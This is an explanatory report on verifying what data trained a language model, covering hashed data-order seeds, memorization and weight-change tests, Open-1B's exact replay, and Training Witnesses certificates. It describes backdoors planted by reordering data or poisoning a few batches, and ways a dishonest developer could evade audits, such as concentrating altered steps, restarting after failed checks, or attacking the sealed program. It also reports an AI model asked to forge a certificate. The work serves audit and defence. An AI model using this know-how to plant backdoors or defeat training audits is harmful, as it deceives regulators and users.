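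On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, a normally trained model classified 90.5% of test images correctly. Putting whole batches in a harmful order reduced this to 78–80%. When the attacker rearranged individual images, no model did better than 31%, and each reached its best score in the first epoch, while the attacker was still only observing the data. After that, the models mostly did no better than guessing. On a set of news articles, rearranging individual articles lowered accuracy by 2 to 34 percentage points, but reordering whole batches made almost no difference.

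Shumailov and colleagues created backdoors by choosing which ordinary images went into a batch, so that their combined update resembled that of a poisoned batch. When the attacker had access to the model, the backdoor worked 91% of the time on average, compared with 99% for a conventional attack with altered images. Inspecting every item in the dataset would reveal nothing suspicious. A checker therefore needs to know the order of the data and have some assurance that nobody chose that order for its effect.

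### A seed computed from the data

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) define Proof-of-Training-Data as a procedure by which a developer convinces a checker that particular data produced a particular set of weights. The developer hands over a transcript with the data, its order, the code, the settings and the checkpoints. The checker must establish that the checkpoints came from that data and that no other dataset would fit them equally well.

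Their solution to the second problem is to compute the seed from the data:

*s* = H(H(*d*₁), H(*d*₂), …, H(*d*ₙ), *r*)

Here H is a hash function, *d*₁ to *d*ₙ are the documents in their original order, and *r* is a 32-bit number. The developer picks *r*, which allows them to run several experiments on the same data. The seed *s* determines the initial weights and the shuffle. Anyone with the document hashes and *r* can recompute *s*.

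A toy version uses four documents, A to D, with the hashes 17, 42, 8 and 63, and *r* = 5. It combines these five numbers by starting from 0 and, for each number in turn, multiplying the running total by 31, adding the number, and keeping the remainder after dividing by 97. The running totals are 17, 84, 90, 40 and 81, so the seed is 81. Four documents have 24 possible orders, numbered from 0 in alphabetical order. Dividing 81 by 24 leaves a remainder of 9, which selects the order B, C, D, A.

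Now change one letter in document C, and suppose that its hash becomes 29. The running totals are 17, 84, 14, 12 and 86. Dividing 86 by 24 leaves 14, which gives the order C, B, A, D:

| Version of C | Seed | Order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 81 | B, C, D, A |
| One letter changed | 86 | C, B, A, D |

Editing one document in C changes the position of every document in the training order, and so changes every batch. A developer who trained on the original C and later wants to declare the edited version must present a log with the new order, but the checkpoints come from a run with the old one. The initial weights no longer match either. Replacing a few batches, as in the forgeries of Thudi and colleagues, therefore no longer works.

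In the toy version, about one edit in 24 would leave the order unchanged by chance. SHA-256 has about 10⁷⁷ possible outputs, and the only known way to get a convenient one is to keep trying different inputs. The same obstacle prevents a developer from sorting text by difficulty or designing examples to push the weights in a chosen direction, because both require knowing what the weights will be when the model reaches that text.

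Choi and colleagues also argue that nobody could feasibly find a seed whose initial weights lead to a chosen final model. Their argument is informal, and they acknowledge that it fails for simple linear models, which end up with nearly the same weights whatever their initial weights were.

The seed doesn't stop a developer who plans the lie before training. They could compute the seed from a list that leaves out some text, train in the resulting order, and add the undeclared text during training. The checker needs further tests to find out whether the model trained on the declared text and nothing else.

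### Testing what the model has just learned

The next test relies on the part of memorization that fades soon after a model trains on a passage, while the test for copied models uses the part that lasts. Choi and colleagues measure memorization as the average loss on held-out text minus the loss on the passage. The developer holds out the last part of the shuffled data, so the seed also determines which text is held out.

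Suppose the loss on held-out text is 3.20 at one checkpoint and 3.18 at the next, while the loss on a passage falls from 3.15 to 2.98. Memorization, the gap between the two losses, rises by 0.15, from 0.05 to 0.20. If the developer used the passage between those checkpoints, as it claims, this rise should be larger than for most other training text.

To check the declared order, the checker samples windows from a segment (the text used between two checkpoints) and counts how many have a larger jump than the median for all the training data. If the segment had nothing to do with the checkpoint, about half would. With 100 windows, a count of 65 or more would occur by chance about once in 500 tests. The test can show that a window belongs to a segment, but not to a particular step. The developer must save at least two checkpoints per epoch, or there would be only one segment to choose from.

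The checker can use a similar count to test whether the developer skipped some of the declared text. The checker first finds the jump value below which 10% of held-out windows fall. If the model trained on the whole segment, very few of the segment's windows should fall below that value. If the developer skipped half the segment, that half behaves like held-out text, so at least 5% of the segment's windows should fall below it. Dividing the observed share by 10% therefore gives an upper limit on the fraction skipped. For example, if 1% of the windows fall below the value, the developer skipped at most about a tenth of the segment.

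### Weight changes and selective retraining

Undeclared text needs a different test because the checker has no copy of it. Choi and colleagues measure the distance between the weights at successive checkpoints. Extra training usually moves the weights further, so a segment with an unusually large distance compared with its neighbors is suspicious. They also look for sudden changes in the loss on held-out text.

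These tests take little enough compute to run on every segment. For suspicious segments, the checker loads the checkpoint from the start of the segment, repeats the training on the declared data and measures how far the result is from the next checkpoint. The checker divides this distance by the average distance that the original and repeated runs moved the weights, so that the same tolerance works for large and small changes. The checker also repeats the training for some randomly chosen segments, because if a developer had added text to every segment, all the weight changes would be larger and none would stand out.

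### Results for GPT-2 and Pythia

Choi and colleagues ran their main experiments on GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters. They trained it for 18,000 steps on 8.8 billion tokens of web text, slightly less than one epoch, and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They also tested Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, which they could do without new training runs because the models' data order was published.

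For honest GPT-2 records, average memorization of each segment was highest at the checkpoint right after it, as expected. The researchers then made four kinds of false record:

| False record | Test on GPT-2 | What revealed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two runs presented as one | Switch to a different run after the ninth checkpoint | A jump in the weights, and no memory of text from before the switch |
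| Invented checkpoints | Mixtures of the weights from two real checkpoints | No memorization of the text supposedly used |
| Declared text left out | 5%, 50% or 95% of the text skipped | Too many windows that behaved like held-out text |
| Undeclared text added | One segment with 50% more web text, or 5% more in the form of program code | A larger change in the weights, confirmed by retraining |

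The invented checkpoints show why the checker needs several tests. The researchers chose the mixtures so that the loss on held-out text declined smoothly, so the loss alone did not reveal the gap. When text was added, the loss revealed the change but the memorization test showed no difference.

Results for Pythia were better with larger models. The estimate of skipped text was useless for the 70-million-parameter model but gave a tight limit for the two larger ones. Retraining still revealed an addition of one part in 32 with the smallest model. Memorization weakened toward the end of training, as the learning rate fell, though it remained clear in the 1-billion-parameter model. This is a drawback because developers often save their most specialized data for the end.

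The new tests take about 1.3% as much computing as training. The checker samples 1% of the data and does the equivalent of four loss calculations for each sampled window. Each calculation takes about a third of the computing of a training pass (4 × 1% ÷ 3). On top of this, retraining just one of GPT-2's 18 segments adds another 5.6%.

### What the tests miss

Choi and colleagues describe their method as a first proposal with no proof of security. Its most important gap is that the tests would not reliably detect a modest amount of undeclared text in a few segments, so the researchers say the method can't yet find copyright violations or planted backdoors. The 250 documents in the poisoning experiments were a far smaller share of the data than any addition they tested. Small direct edits to the weights could also escape detection, and a developer might hide a large change by misreporting the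 settings or combining several kinds of false record.

The developer must also finalize the data before training on it, because they compute the seed from the data. If the data arrives in stages, they can compute a new seed for each stage, provided that each stage is too large for them to try every order. Reinforcement learning doesn't fit this scheme, because the model generates much of its own training data by attempting tasks. Ordinary repairs during training also make a record harder to check. When PaLM's developers skipped batches after a loss spike, they departed from the planned order, and a checker would have to decide whether to believe their explanation for each skip.

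The checker sees everything, including the data, code and weights, and needs hardware that can repeat parts of the training run. Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on an isolated computing cluster that both sides trust, and sharing only hashes beforehand. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists reinforcement learning and confidentiality as unsolved problems for the method.

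### Checks proposed since 2023

Exact replay would remove the tolerance that forgers exploit. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), Srivastava, Arora and Boneh got identical weights on three types of NVIDIA GPU for an image classifier with 23 million parameters and for GPT-2. In their method, the trainer calculates with more digits than the model needs, rounds the results, and records the direction of rounding in borderline cases so that an auditor can round the same way.

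The auditor repeats the whole run and compares the resulting Merkle root with the trainer's. If the roots differ, the two parties compare hashes further down their trees, halving the range each time, until they find the first checkpoint that differs. With 1,024 checkpoints this takes about ten comparisons, and a judge then has to repeat only the training between that checkpoint and the one before it.

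Srivastava and colleagues object that the memorization test depends on models temporarily overfitting their data, which may not always happen. Their own method avoids that assumption but requires a full second training run. *OVIG* (2026) describes a system that uses less computation by replaying only selected intervals, but it must again allow for small differences between devices.

Researchers have also considered these tests for agreements between countries that don't trust each other. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) call the random starting weights, random order and memorization checks powerful defenses, but note that there have been few experiments. They recommend inspecting the training code because it, like the data, may be deceptive. They would also compare the declared training with the total computing done in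 a data center, which limits how much computing a developer can use for undeclared runs or to produce a false record. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that individual chips could occasionally save part of the weights, giving the checker evidence that doesn't come from the developer's log.

*ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) returns to Berghoff's problem of choosing which parts to repeat. The system is for customers who pay another company to fine-tune a model. The company commits to its records before the auditor draws any samples. This prevents later changes, but the researchers stress that it doesn't make the records true. If an auditor samples 10 of 200 steps at random and one step is bad, the chance of finding it is 5%. If ten steps are bad, the chance of finding at least one is only 41%.

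ReplayAudit improves the odds by checking more of the steps with unusual losses or weight changes. In tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, it flagged 9 of 15 steps with a wrong learning rate as unusual, but only 1 of 15 steps in which the company had skipped the update. On a smaller model, the targeted audit took 49% less time than random sampling for one kind of wrong learning rate and 67% less for another. For skipped updates that didn't look unusual, it took 38% longer. These comparisons used sample sizes chosen with knowledge of the cheating, which a real auditor wouldn't have.

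None of these methods lets a checker rule out a small undeclared addition without repeating the training steps that would have contained it. Liu and Sharma (2026) make the same objection to memorization tests in *Training Witnesses*. Like Donaghy and colleagues, they have the training software commit to every step as it happens. A cryptographic proof of the whole run could in principle rule out such an addition without revealing the data, but Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, consider the computation prohibitive for large language models.

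## Open-1B and Training Witnesses: records tied to every step

Two projects from September 2026 collect evidence at every training step, so a checker can test individual steps without repeating the whole run. Open-1B is a language model from Gensyn, a company that builds software for checking machine-learning computations. Donaghy and colleagues made its training exactly repeatable on ordinary computers and released the data, code and checkpoints, so outsiders can repeat any step. Training Witnesses, by Liu and Sharma, lets developers keep their data private. A sealed program on the developer's own machines records every training step and replays a random 1% of the steps.

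Open-1B has 1.61 billion parameters. It trained on 400 billion tokens in 80,957 steps, using 48 NVIDIA H100 GPUs in six machines. The 332 million documents in its dataset come from four public collections:

| Collection | Content | Share of tokens | Tokens per document | Share of documents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DCLM-Baseline | Web pages | 66.7% | 1,252 | 72% |
| FineWeb-Edu | Educational web pages | 13.3% | 1,005 | 18% |
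| The Stack v2 | Program code | 12.0% | 1,978 | 8% |
| Proof-Pile-2 | Science and mathematics | 8.0% | 6,743 | 2% |

The run used 89% of this data, so no document came up twice. Near-duplicates may have appeared, because the developers didn't remove pages found in both web collections.

### One stream of text for any number of GPUs

Each of the three random generators that fix the order of the data has its own seed:

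- The source generator, which picks the collection for the next document, starts from the seed of the run, 42. Long documents would take up too much of the mixture if it used the token shares directly, so it divides each share by the average document length. Proof-Pile-2 therefore supplies only about 2% of the documents.
- The shard generator, which orders the files of a collection, has a seed that combines the run's seed, a SHA-256 hash of the collection's name and the epoch number.
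- The document generator, which orders the documents in a file, has a seed that also includes the file.

The hash of the name has to be SHA-256 because Python's built-in hash gives a different value for the same name each time a program starts.

Suppose there are two web files, the first with documents *a* and *b* and the second with *c* and *d*, and one mathematics file with *e* and *f*. The shard generator puts the second web file first, and the document generator orders the web documents as *d*, *c* and *b*, *a* and the mathematics documents as *f*, *e*. If the source generator then picks web, web, mathematics, web, the stream begins *d*, *c*, *f*, *b*. None of these choices depends on the number of GPUs.

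The software cuts this stream into windows, numbered from 0, and gives each step the next batch of them. A batch has 768 windows for the first 4 billion tokens, 1,152 up to 360 billion, and 2,304 for the rest. These three phases take 1,272, 75,446 and 4,239 steps, which add up to the published total. Step 50,000 therefore uses windows 57,110,400 to 57,111,551.

The software divides the batch among the GPUs only after that. With 48 GPUs, each gets 24 windows at step 50,000, and with 16, each would get 72. In a conventional loader, each GPU has its own generator and its own share of the files, so the batches change with the number of GPUs. In Open-1B's design, the number of GPUs should still divide the batch evenly, or some would be idle.

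To resume after a failure, the software needs only the number of documents used from each collection, the epoch counts, the state of the source generator and the unfinished window. This record includes no information about the cluster, so the run can continue with the same data on a different number of GPUs.

### The same result on different chips

Replaying a step exactly also requires identical arithmetic. PyTorch's deterministic mode gives the same result each time on one machine, but the result can still differ on another type of GPU. Gensyn's RepOps library produces identical bits on CPUs, NVIDIA GPUs and Apple GPUs. It adds numbers in the same order on every chip, which removes the main source of differences but not all of them.

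Chips can differ in how they calculate *a* × *b* + *c*, which is very common in neural networks. Suppose two chips keep two significant digits and calculate 1.1 × 1.1 − 1.2. A chip that rounds after multiplying turns 1.21 into 1.2 and gets 0, while a chip that rounds only after both operations gets 0.01. RepOps always rounds after multiplying.

Chips also differ in how they handle numbers very close to zero. Apple GPUs replace them with zero, while other processors normally keep them. RepOps replaces them with zero on every chip, since it can't make Apple GPUs keep them. It calculates each random number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence, so the result doesn't depend on how a chip divides up the work.

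### Replaying a step on one machine

During training, the software computed a hash at every step that covered the batch, the weights, the optimizer's state and the gradients. An auditor repeats a step and compares hashes:

1. Load the last published checkpoint before the step. Donaghy and colleagues released one for every 100 steps.
2. Rebuild the batch from the stream.
3. Do the work of each of the 48 GPUs in turn, keeping a running total of the gradients.
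4. Combine the totals in the cluster's order. Within each machine, add the results of its eight GPUs one after another. Then add machines 0 and 1, and machines 2 and 3, and combine those two sums. Finally, add the sum of machines 4 and 5.
5. Update the weights, compute the hash and compare it with the published one.

Rounding depends on the cluster, even though the text in a batch doesn't, so in step 4 the replay has to copy the layout of the original machines.

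Checking step 50,050 means starting from the checkpoint at step 50,000 and replaying 50 steps. Based on the speed Donaghy and colleagues measured on a machine with eight H100s, a single H100 would need about 15 minutes for a typical step and 2.4 years for the whole run. They therefore propose that many volunteers share the work. The run divides into 810 stretches of up to 100 steps, and most would take one H100 about a day. If every stretch matched, and each started from the hash at which the previous one ended, the volunteers would together have verified the whole run. Anyone relying on the result would still have to trust the volunteers' reports or repeat some of the stretches.

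A match rules out any undeclared text at the replayed step, even a single document, which the statistical checks described earlier can't do. Steps that nobody has replayed remain unchecked. The declared data may still be unsafe, though anyone can search the published data for planted pages.

### Restarts and skipped steps

Engineering problems split the run into seven segments, each restarted from a saved checkpoint. Training took 27.8 days over a 29.5-day period. The restarts repeated some steps, and Donaghy and colleagues used the hashes from both passes to check that the software had resumed correctly. Both updates for a repeated step have to be identical in this run, whereas in the Marin and K2-Horizon runs a repeated step number could refer to two different updates.

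The software also skipped five updates whenever the gradient's overall size exceeded 5. This happened at steps 1,782 and 43,737, so it skipped ten updates in total. The total of 80,957 steps includes these ten, and the token count adds up only if it includes their batches. About 11,520 windows therefore appear in the data order without having changed the weights. These skips are easier to reconstruct than PaLM's because the later batches kept their positions and the software applied a fixed rule.

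However, an auditor needs to know exactly when the rule applied. The largest gradient of the run, 7.06 at step 247, didn't trigger a skip, presumably because the rule wasn't active that early.

### What exact repeatability cost

Donaghy and colleagues compared their software with an ordinary PyTorch version of the same model. The figures are in thousands of tokens per second:

| Software | One machine | Six machines |
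| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary PyTorch | 288 | 1,136 |
| RepOps without hashing | 42.1 | 217.5 |
| RepOps with hashing, as in the real run | 40.0 | 169.4 |

On six machines, RepOps was 5.2 times slower than PyTorch, or 6.7 times slower with hashing. The gap was wider on one machine, and it narrowed on six mainly because the cluster's slow network delayed PyTorch more than RepOps.

Hashing took about 6 seconds per step regardless of how many machines shared the work, which adds up to five or six days over the run. The software copied everything from the GPUs to the main processors before hashing it. Donaghy and colleagues expect that hashing on the GPUs instead would nearly eliminate the delay.

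Open-1B does most of its calculations with less precise 8-bit integers to save time, because RepOps was 12 times slower than PyTorch on one machine with the more usual 16-bit numbers. The loss gradually drifted about 0.2 from that of the 16-bit PyTorch version, presumably for the worse. Partly because the software was slow, the model trained on only a tenth as much text as OLMo 2 1B. It scored 50.1 on a set of ten benchmarks, compared with 61.5 for OLMo 2 1B.

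### Who has checked Open-1B?

The data is fully public, but RepOps is proprietary. Auditors who use it have to trust that the library does what Gensyn says, and if it had a flaw, they would all get the same wrong answer. Someone could write an independent version, but it would have to reproduce every rounding decision.

Auditors will also need to keep the original version of the library. A related Gensyn product uses RepOps to run finished models, and Gensyn warns in its documentation that some results from older releases no longer verify because an update changed the last bits of one operation's output. A similar update to the training software could make an honest run fail verification.

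Gensyn has a commercial interest in the method. Its *Verde* describes a market in which anyone can sell computing power, and the company needs a way to check the work of sellers it doesn't trust. *Gensyn's Vision*, a profile by the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, reports that Gensyn has raised more than $80 million, issued its own digital token and planned to build auditable training products in 2026.

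No outside group appears to have published an audit of Open-1B. The security company Trail of Bits reviewed other Gensyn software in April 2026, but its reports, *Gensyn Buyback-and-Burn Vault* (2026) and *Gensyn Delphi Dynamic Paramutuel Markets* (2026), cover blockchain programs, not RepOps or the training run.

### What Training Witnesses records

Few commercial developers would publish their data, code and weights as Gensyn did. In the design by Liu and Sharma, outsiders receive a certificate, a chain of signed records with one record per step. The sealed program makes each record as follows:

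1. Before the step, record a fingerprint of the weights, a fingerprint of the optimizer's state and two hashes of the batch.
2. After the step, record fingerprints of the new weights and state.
3. Compute a number between 0 and 1 from a hash of these entries and the previous record. If the number is 0.01 or less, replay the step.
4. For a replay, go back to the earlier weights and state, run the declared update on the declared batch, and compare the results.
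5. Sign the record with a key that the program uses only once.

The program decides whether to replay a step after the developer has committed to it. The decision also depends on a secret inside the program, so the developer can't predict which steps are safe to alter.

The replay happens on the same machines as the training, so the arithmetic doesn't have to give the same result on every chip. The person checking the certificate confirms that the chain is unbroken, the signatures are valid and the program replayed the right steps. They don't have to replay anything themselves, so checking takes only one ordinary processor core and little memory.

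A developer could also try to hide training text in the update code. To detect this, the system exports the compiled update as a self-contained program and measures its size, since a large dataset would make the program conspicuously big. The system doesn't protect against information hidden in the initial weights, which Liu and Sharma assume the checker can inspect.

### Two hashes for each batch

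The certificate stores a secure hash of the whole batch so that the developer can't change the batch later. It also stores a rolling hash of every run of *L* consecutive tokens so that checkers can search for passages inside the batch. Liu and Sharma's example code sets *L* to 32.

A rolling hash treats the tokens as the digits of a number in some base *a* and keeps the remainder after dividing by a large prime *p*:

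hash = (*d*₁ × *a*ᴸ⁻¹ + *d*₂ × *a*ᴸ⁻² + … + *d*_L) mod *p*

For example, with runs of three tokens, *a* = 10 and *p* = 97, the batch 4, 1, 7, 2, 5 contains the runs 417, 172 and 725, whose hashes are 29, 75 and 46. The software can get from 417 to 172 by removing the 4, multiplying by 10 and adding 2, so it doesn't have to compute each hash from scratch. That makes the method fast enough to use at every position in a batch.

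To check whether a model trained on a passage, a checker hashes each run of 32 tokens in the passage and looks for the results in the certificate. A match also identifies the training step. Because the method checks short runs, it can find a test question within a longer web page, and it tolerates small edits. A passage of 100 tokens contains 69 runs, and changing one token in the middle alters 32 of them but leaves 37 intact. The method cannot check passages shorter than 32 tokens on their own. The question about bones from the contamination experiments has only 13 words, so the checker would have to include some of the surrounding text to reach 32 tokens.

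If none of the hashes appear, the declared batches didn't contain those exact runs of tokens. A developer could use this to show that a benchmark, or a book it had promised to leave out, wasn't in the training data. The check doesn't detect paraphrases or translations. Its result also holds only if the declared batches were the ones the model trained on, which the replays are meant to test.

Rolling hashes are less secure than SHA-256. In the toy example, the tokens 3, 2, 0 also give 29, and anyone who knows *a* and *p* can construct such matches. A checker who finds a surprising match therefore has reason to ask for the batch and compare it with the secure hash.

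### How many altered steps escape

If the program replays each step with a probability of 1%, an altered step escapes with a probability of 99%. The chance that all *k* altered steps escape is 0.99ᵏ:

| Altered steps | Chance that none is replayed |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 99% |
| 4 | 96% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 69 | 50% |
| 250 | 8% |
| 455 | 1% |

The 250 planted documents that were enough to create a backdoor would be hard to hide if each fell in a different training step. On Pythia's schedule, the software would cut them into about 455 windows, making them even harder to hide.

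Liu and Sharma altered the data of a 100-million-parameter model by replacing, adding or removing sequences, and the detection rates closely matched their calculations. They report near-certain detection for any amount of poison known to be effective. But they spread the changes evenly over the run, and a dishonest developer could concentrate them in a few steps. Souly and colleagues needed only four fully poisoned batches to install a backdoor in Pythia, and four altered steps would go undetected 96% of the time. To catch at least one of them with 95% probability, the program would have to replay about 53% of all steps.

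The arithmetic also assumes that a replay always exposes an altered step. This is reasonable for undeclared text if the optimizer is AdamW, because different text changes the optimizer's running averages, which a replay compares in full. The formal guarantee is much weaker because it allows for an attacker who changes only the weights, without changing their fingerprint. Detecting that change would depend on comparing a single randomly chosen weight.

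Restarts are another difficulty. A developer who altered 250 steps and started again after every failed check would pass after about 12 attempts on average. Liu and Sharma's security argument therefore holds only if the checker registers each attempt and treats an abandoned run as a failure. Developers of large models routinely return to earlier checkpoints for legitimate reasons, so a practical version would need to accept such restarts without giving dishonest developers more chances to pass.

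### The weight fingerprint

Replaying a step shows that one set of weights led to the next, but a developer could still swap in different weights between steps or release a different model at the end. Fingerprints of the weights prevent both. The fingerprint recorded after each step must equal the one recorded before the next, and anyone with the released weights can compute their fingerprint and look for it in the certificate.

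Liu and Sharma's program multiplies each row of weights by a few fixed random vectors and hashes only the results. A hash of all the weights would serve the same purpose, but they wanted something quick enough to compute at every update.

For example, multiplying a row of three weights, (3, 1, 2), by the matching numbers in a vector, (1/3, 2/3, 2/3), and adding the products gives 3. If an attacker changes the first weight to 5, the result becomes 3⅔. To bring it back to 3, the attacker has to change another weight, for instance by lowering the second to 0. A hidden change must affect at least two weights in the same row if there is one vector, and at least *l* + 1 if there are *l* vectors.

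The program and the checker also compare a few weights at random positions. An attacker who wants to keep the fingerprint unchanged has to alter more weights, which makes these spot checks more likely to catch a change. In a model with a billion weights, though, the proven minimum number of altered weights is still a tiny fraction of the total.

Liu and Sharma therefore also tested whether they could change how a 100-million-parameter model responded to chosen text without changing its fingerprint. They allowed only changes that should have cancelled out in the fingerprint. The fingerprint still changed for every altered model they reported, probably because rounding kept the changes from cancelling exactly. In another test, some small changes to particular parts of the model went undetected, but they had almost no effect on its output.

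### Speed and the sealed program

Liu and Sharma measured speed and memory use on models with 100 million to 2.02 billion parameters. With two GPUs and 1% of steps replayed, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much GPU memory. The system does most of its extra copying while the GPUs are waiting for data from each other, so the delay is smallest when communication is the bottleneck. These measurements covered about 100 million tokens of training, a tiny part of a normal run for models of this size.

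The speed depends on trusting the sealed program, which holds the signing keys and chooses the steps to replay but runs on a computer that the developer controls. A developer who extracted the keys or altered the program could sign a false certificate that looked valid.

To make this difficult, Liu and Sharma disguise the program's code so that its keys are hard to find. Parts of the system run in the same copy of Python as the developer's code. The sealed program checks that nobody has modified the functions it uses, but Liu and Sharma call this protection "best-effort". In principle, a cryptographic proof could replace the disguised program, but the published speeds are for the disguised version.

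The system hasn't had a full professional security audit. Liu and Sharma gave the software to Kimi K3, a Chinese AI model, and told it to produce a valid certificate for a model that had trained on undeclared data. It tried for eight hours and failed. This failure is weak evidence of security, because a developer with a valuable model to protect could spend months on the problem and would need to succeed only once.

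### Choosing between the two designs

| | Open-1B | Training Witnesses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who replays steps | Anyone | A program on the developer's machines |
| Which steps | Any that auditors choose, at any time | A random 1%, during training |
| What the checker has to trust | Gensyn's closed library | The sealed program |
| Training time compared with normal | 5.2 times, or 6.7 with hashing | Up to 1.19 times |
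| Data | Public | Can stay private |
| Largest test | 1.61 billion parameters, 400 billion tokens | 2.02 billion parameters, about 100 million tokens |

Open-1B offers much stronger evidence than Training Witnesses, because a doubtful reader can choose a step and repeat it years later. Auditors can also check every step in a suspect stretch of the run. With Training Witnesses, the program chooses which steps to replay during training, and anyone who later doubts a step it didn't replay has to ask the developer for the data and weights.

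The private design is more realistic for a company with competitors. Few companies would accept training that takes five times as long, but they might tolerate 19% longer if customers or regulators demanded proof. The certificate is less useful if the developer has a strong motive to cheat, because the developer is also best placed to attack the sealed program. Running that program on hardware controlled by someone else would help, but the developer would then have to trust the hardware's owner with its data.

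*OVIG* avoids both the sealed program and the slow arithmetic by replaying selected intervals and tolerating rounding differences. In one test, it added 14.3% to the computation. But a majority of the committee that does the replays must be honest, the developer has to show the committee the data for those intervals, and a change small enough to look like a rounding difference can go undetected.

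There is little evidence that either design works for the largest models. Open-1B's cluster had 48 GPUs. Its method of combining results between machines was 1.1 times slower than the standard one on two machines and 3.5 times slower on six. Liu and Sharma's main speed tests used two GPUs.

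## What the records cost and what they disclose

The slowdowns in Open-1B and Training Witnesses come mainly from making the arithmetic repeatable and checking the weights. Recording which data the model used and in what order takes far less computation, and the record is small unless it includes the training text. So the stronger objection to publishing the record is that rivals, claimants and attackers could learn from it.

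### Half a terabyte without the text

Take a run of 15 trillion tokens in windows of 8,192 tokens, and suppose that no document repeats. If the documents are as long as those in Open-1B's mixture, which average 1,356 tokens, the run uses 1.8 billion windows and 11 billion documents:

| Record | Contents | Size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Order of the windows | 1.8 billion numbers of 8 bytes | 15 GB |
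| Link from windows to documents | 11 billion document numbers of 8 bytes, plus a 16-byte starting point for each window | 118 GB |
| Document hashes | 11 billion SHA-256 hashes of 32 bytes | 350 GB |
| Tokens | 15 trillion numbers of 4 bytes | 60 TB |

Without the tokens, the total is less than 500 GB. A single copy of the weights of a 405-billion-parameter model takes about 810 GB (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026, *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*), and developers save many such copies during a run. The 32-byte replay records would add at most 59 GB, the total if every microbatch contained only one window. A processor core that hashes a gigabyte per second would hash the 60 TB of documents in about 17 hours.

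Shorter hashes would save some space, but not enough to justify the risk of different documents sharing a hash. With 8-byte hashes, about three pairs of different documents would match by chance. With 16 bytes, accidental matches practically disappear, but a well-funded attacker who writes both documents could find a matching pair after about 2⁶⁴ attempts. The saving would be less than 200 GB.

Storage is a more serious objection to keeping the text, because the tokens take up about 170 times as much space as the hashes. A large developer can still afford the disks. The weights from 100 successive steps take up 81 TB, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider modest for a large computing cluster. But 60 TB is a minimum, because it leaves out backups, the index that makes the text searchable, and the original pages, which an auditor needs to check how the developer cleaned them. OpenAI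 told a US court in 2024 that its training text came to several hundred terabytes and was too much to hand over. The developer also has to guard the text for years, including personal or copyrighted material that it might prefer to delete.

### What the order gives away

Suppose a log labels every window with its source. The run has 1,000 steps with 1,000 windows each, and a rival counts the labels:

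| Source | Windows per batch, steps 1–900 | Windows per batch, steps 901–1,000 | Total | Different windows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web | 900 | 400 | 850,000 | 850,000 |
| Code | 80 | 200 | 92,000 | 46,000 |
| Mathematics | 20 | 400 | 58,000 | 14,500 |

The rival now knows that 85% of the mixture came from the web, and that the developer trained on the code twice and the mathematics four times. The rival also knows that mathematics rose from 2% of each batch to 40% in the last tenth of the run. Finding good values for these numbers can take many trial runs. Bergsma and colleagues, for example, trained ten models to compare ten positions for one body of code-rich text.

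The rival can still learn about the data after the labels are deleted. Repeated documents remain visible because each keeps the same number or hash every time. If the log contains plain document hashes, the rival can download the public collections, hash every document in them and fill in many of the labels. The documents that don't match are probably private, licensed or cleaned in a different way, so the rival also gets a rough idea of how much of the data isn't public.

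In 2025 OpenAI asked a court to seal filings, saying they contained proprietary information and technical details that threatened data security, but the judge refused, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Can't Shield 'Sensitive' Files From Public Eye in IP Suit* (2025). In another case, brought by a group of authors, a court ordered OpenAI to produce a complete dataset but let it keep even the dataset's size out of the public record, according to the law firm Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025).

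Lawsuits are another reason for a developer to keep its records private, since a list of documents would help identify people who might sue. Anthropic agreed to pay book authors $1.5 billion in a case about pirated books, according to O'Brien and Noveck (2026), in *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*. A list of sources would also help anyone planning to poison the next model, because it shows which websites the developer collects data from. That risk is a better reason to hide web addresses than to hide the entire record.

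### What a tokenizer already reveals

Outsiders can estimate part of a data mixture without any log. *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase et al., 2024) shows how to do this from the tokenizer, which many developers publish. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes, merges the most common pair of neighbors in a sample of text into one token, and repeats this thousands of times. The list of merges therefore records which pair was most common at each step, and that depends on the mixture.

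For example, suppose that a sample contains only English and program code, and that four pairs of characters occur this often per 1,000 characters:

| Pair | In English | In code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two spaces | 2 | 40 |
| th | 30 | 5 |
| er | 20 | 8 |
| | 0 | 15 |

Let *c* be the share of code. If the tokenizer merged two spaces before "th", then two spaces must have been at least as common:

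2(1 − *c*) + 40*c* ≥ 30(1 − *c*) + 5*c*

This gives *c* ≥ 0.44. If it merged "er" before "()", then 20(1 − *c*) + 8*c* ≥ 15*c*, so *c* ≤ 0.74. Code made up between 44% and 74% of the sample, and further merges would narrow the range. (The example ignores the fact that each merge changes the later counts.)

With this method, Hayase and colleagues precisely recovered the shares for tokenizers they had trained on known mixtures. They then estimated the shares for commercial tokenizers. Languages other than English made up an estimated 39% of the training text for the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4o and 47% for Mistral NeMo's. For the GPT-3.5 and Claude tokenizers, they estimated that about 60% of the text was code.

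These figures describe the text used to build the tokenizer, which may differ from the text used to train the model. A developer could build a tokenizer from a sample with extra code and then train mostly on web pages. The merges also give no information about individual documents, repetitions or timing.

Outsiders have had less success identifying individual training documents. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) cites work showing that tests on a finished model can neither reliably confirm nor rule out that it trained on a particular record. The false alarms that Banaei and colleagues found in 2026, when they compared scientific papers with forum posts, also suggest that such tests are unreliable. A published log would therefore reveal much more to a rival than these methods can.

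### Testing a text against the list

Anyone with an exact copy of a document can check it against a plain list of hashes without the developer's permission. For example, a novelist could do this for a book, or a rival for a billion web pages.

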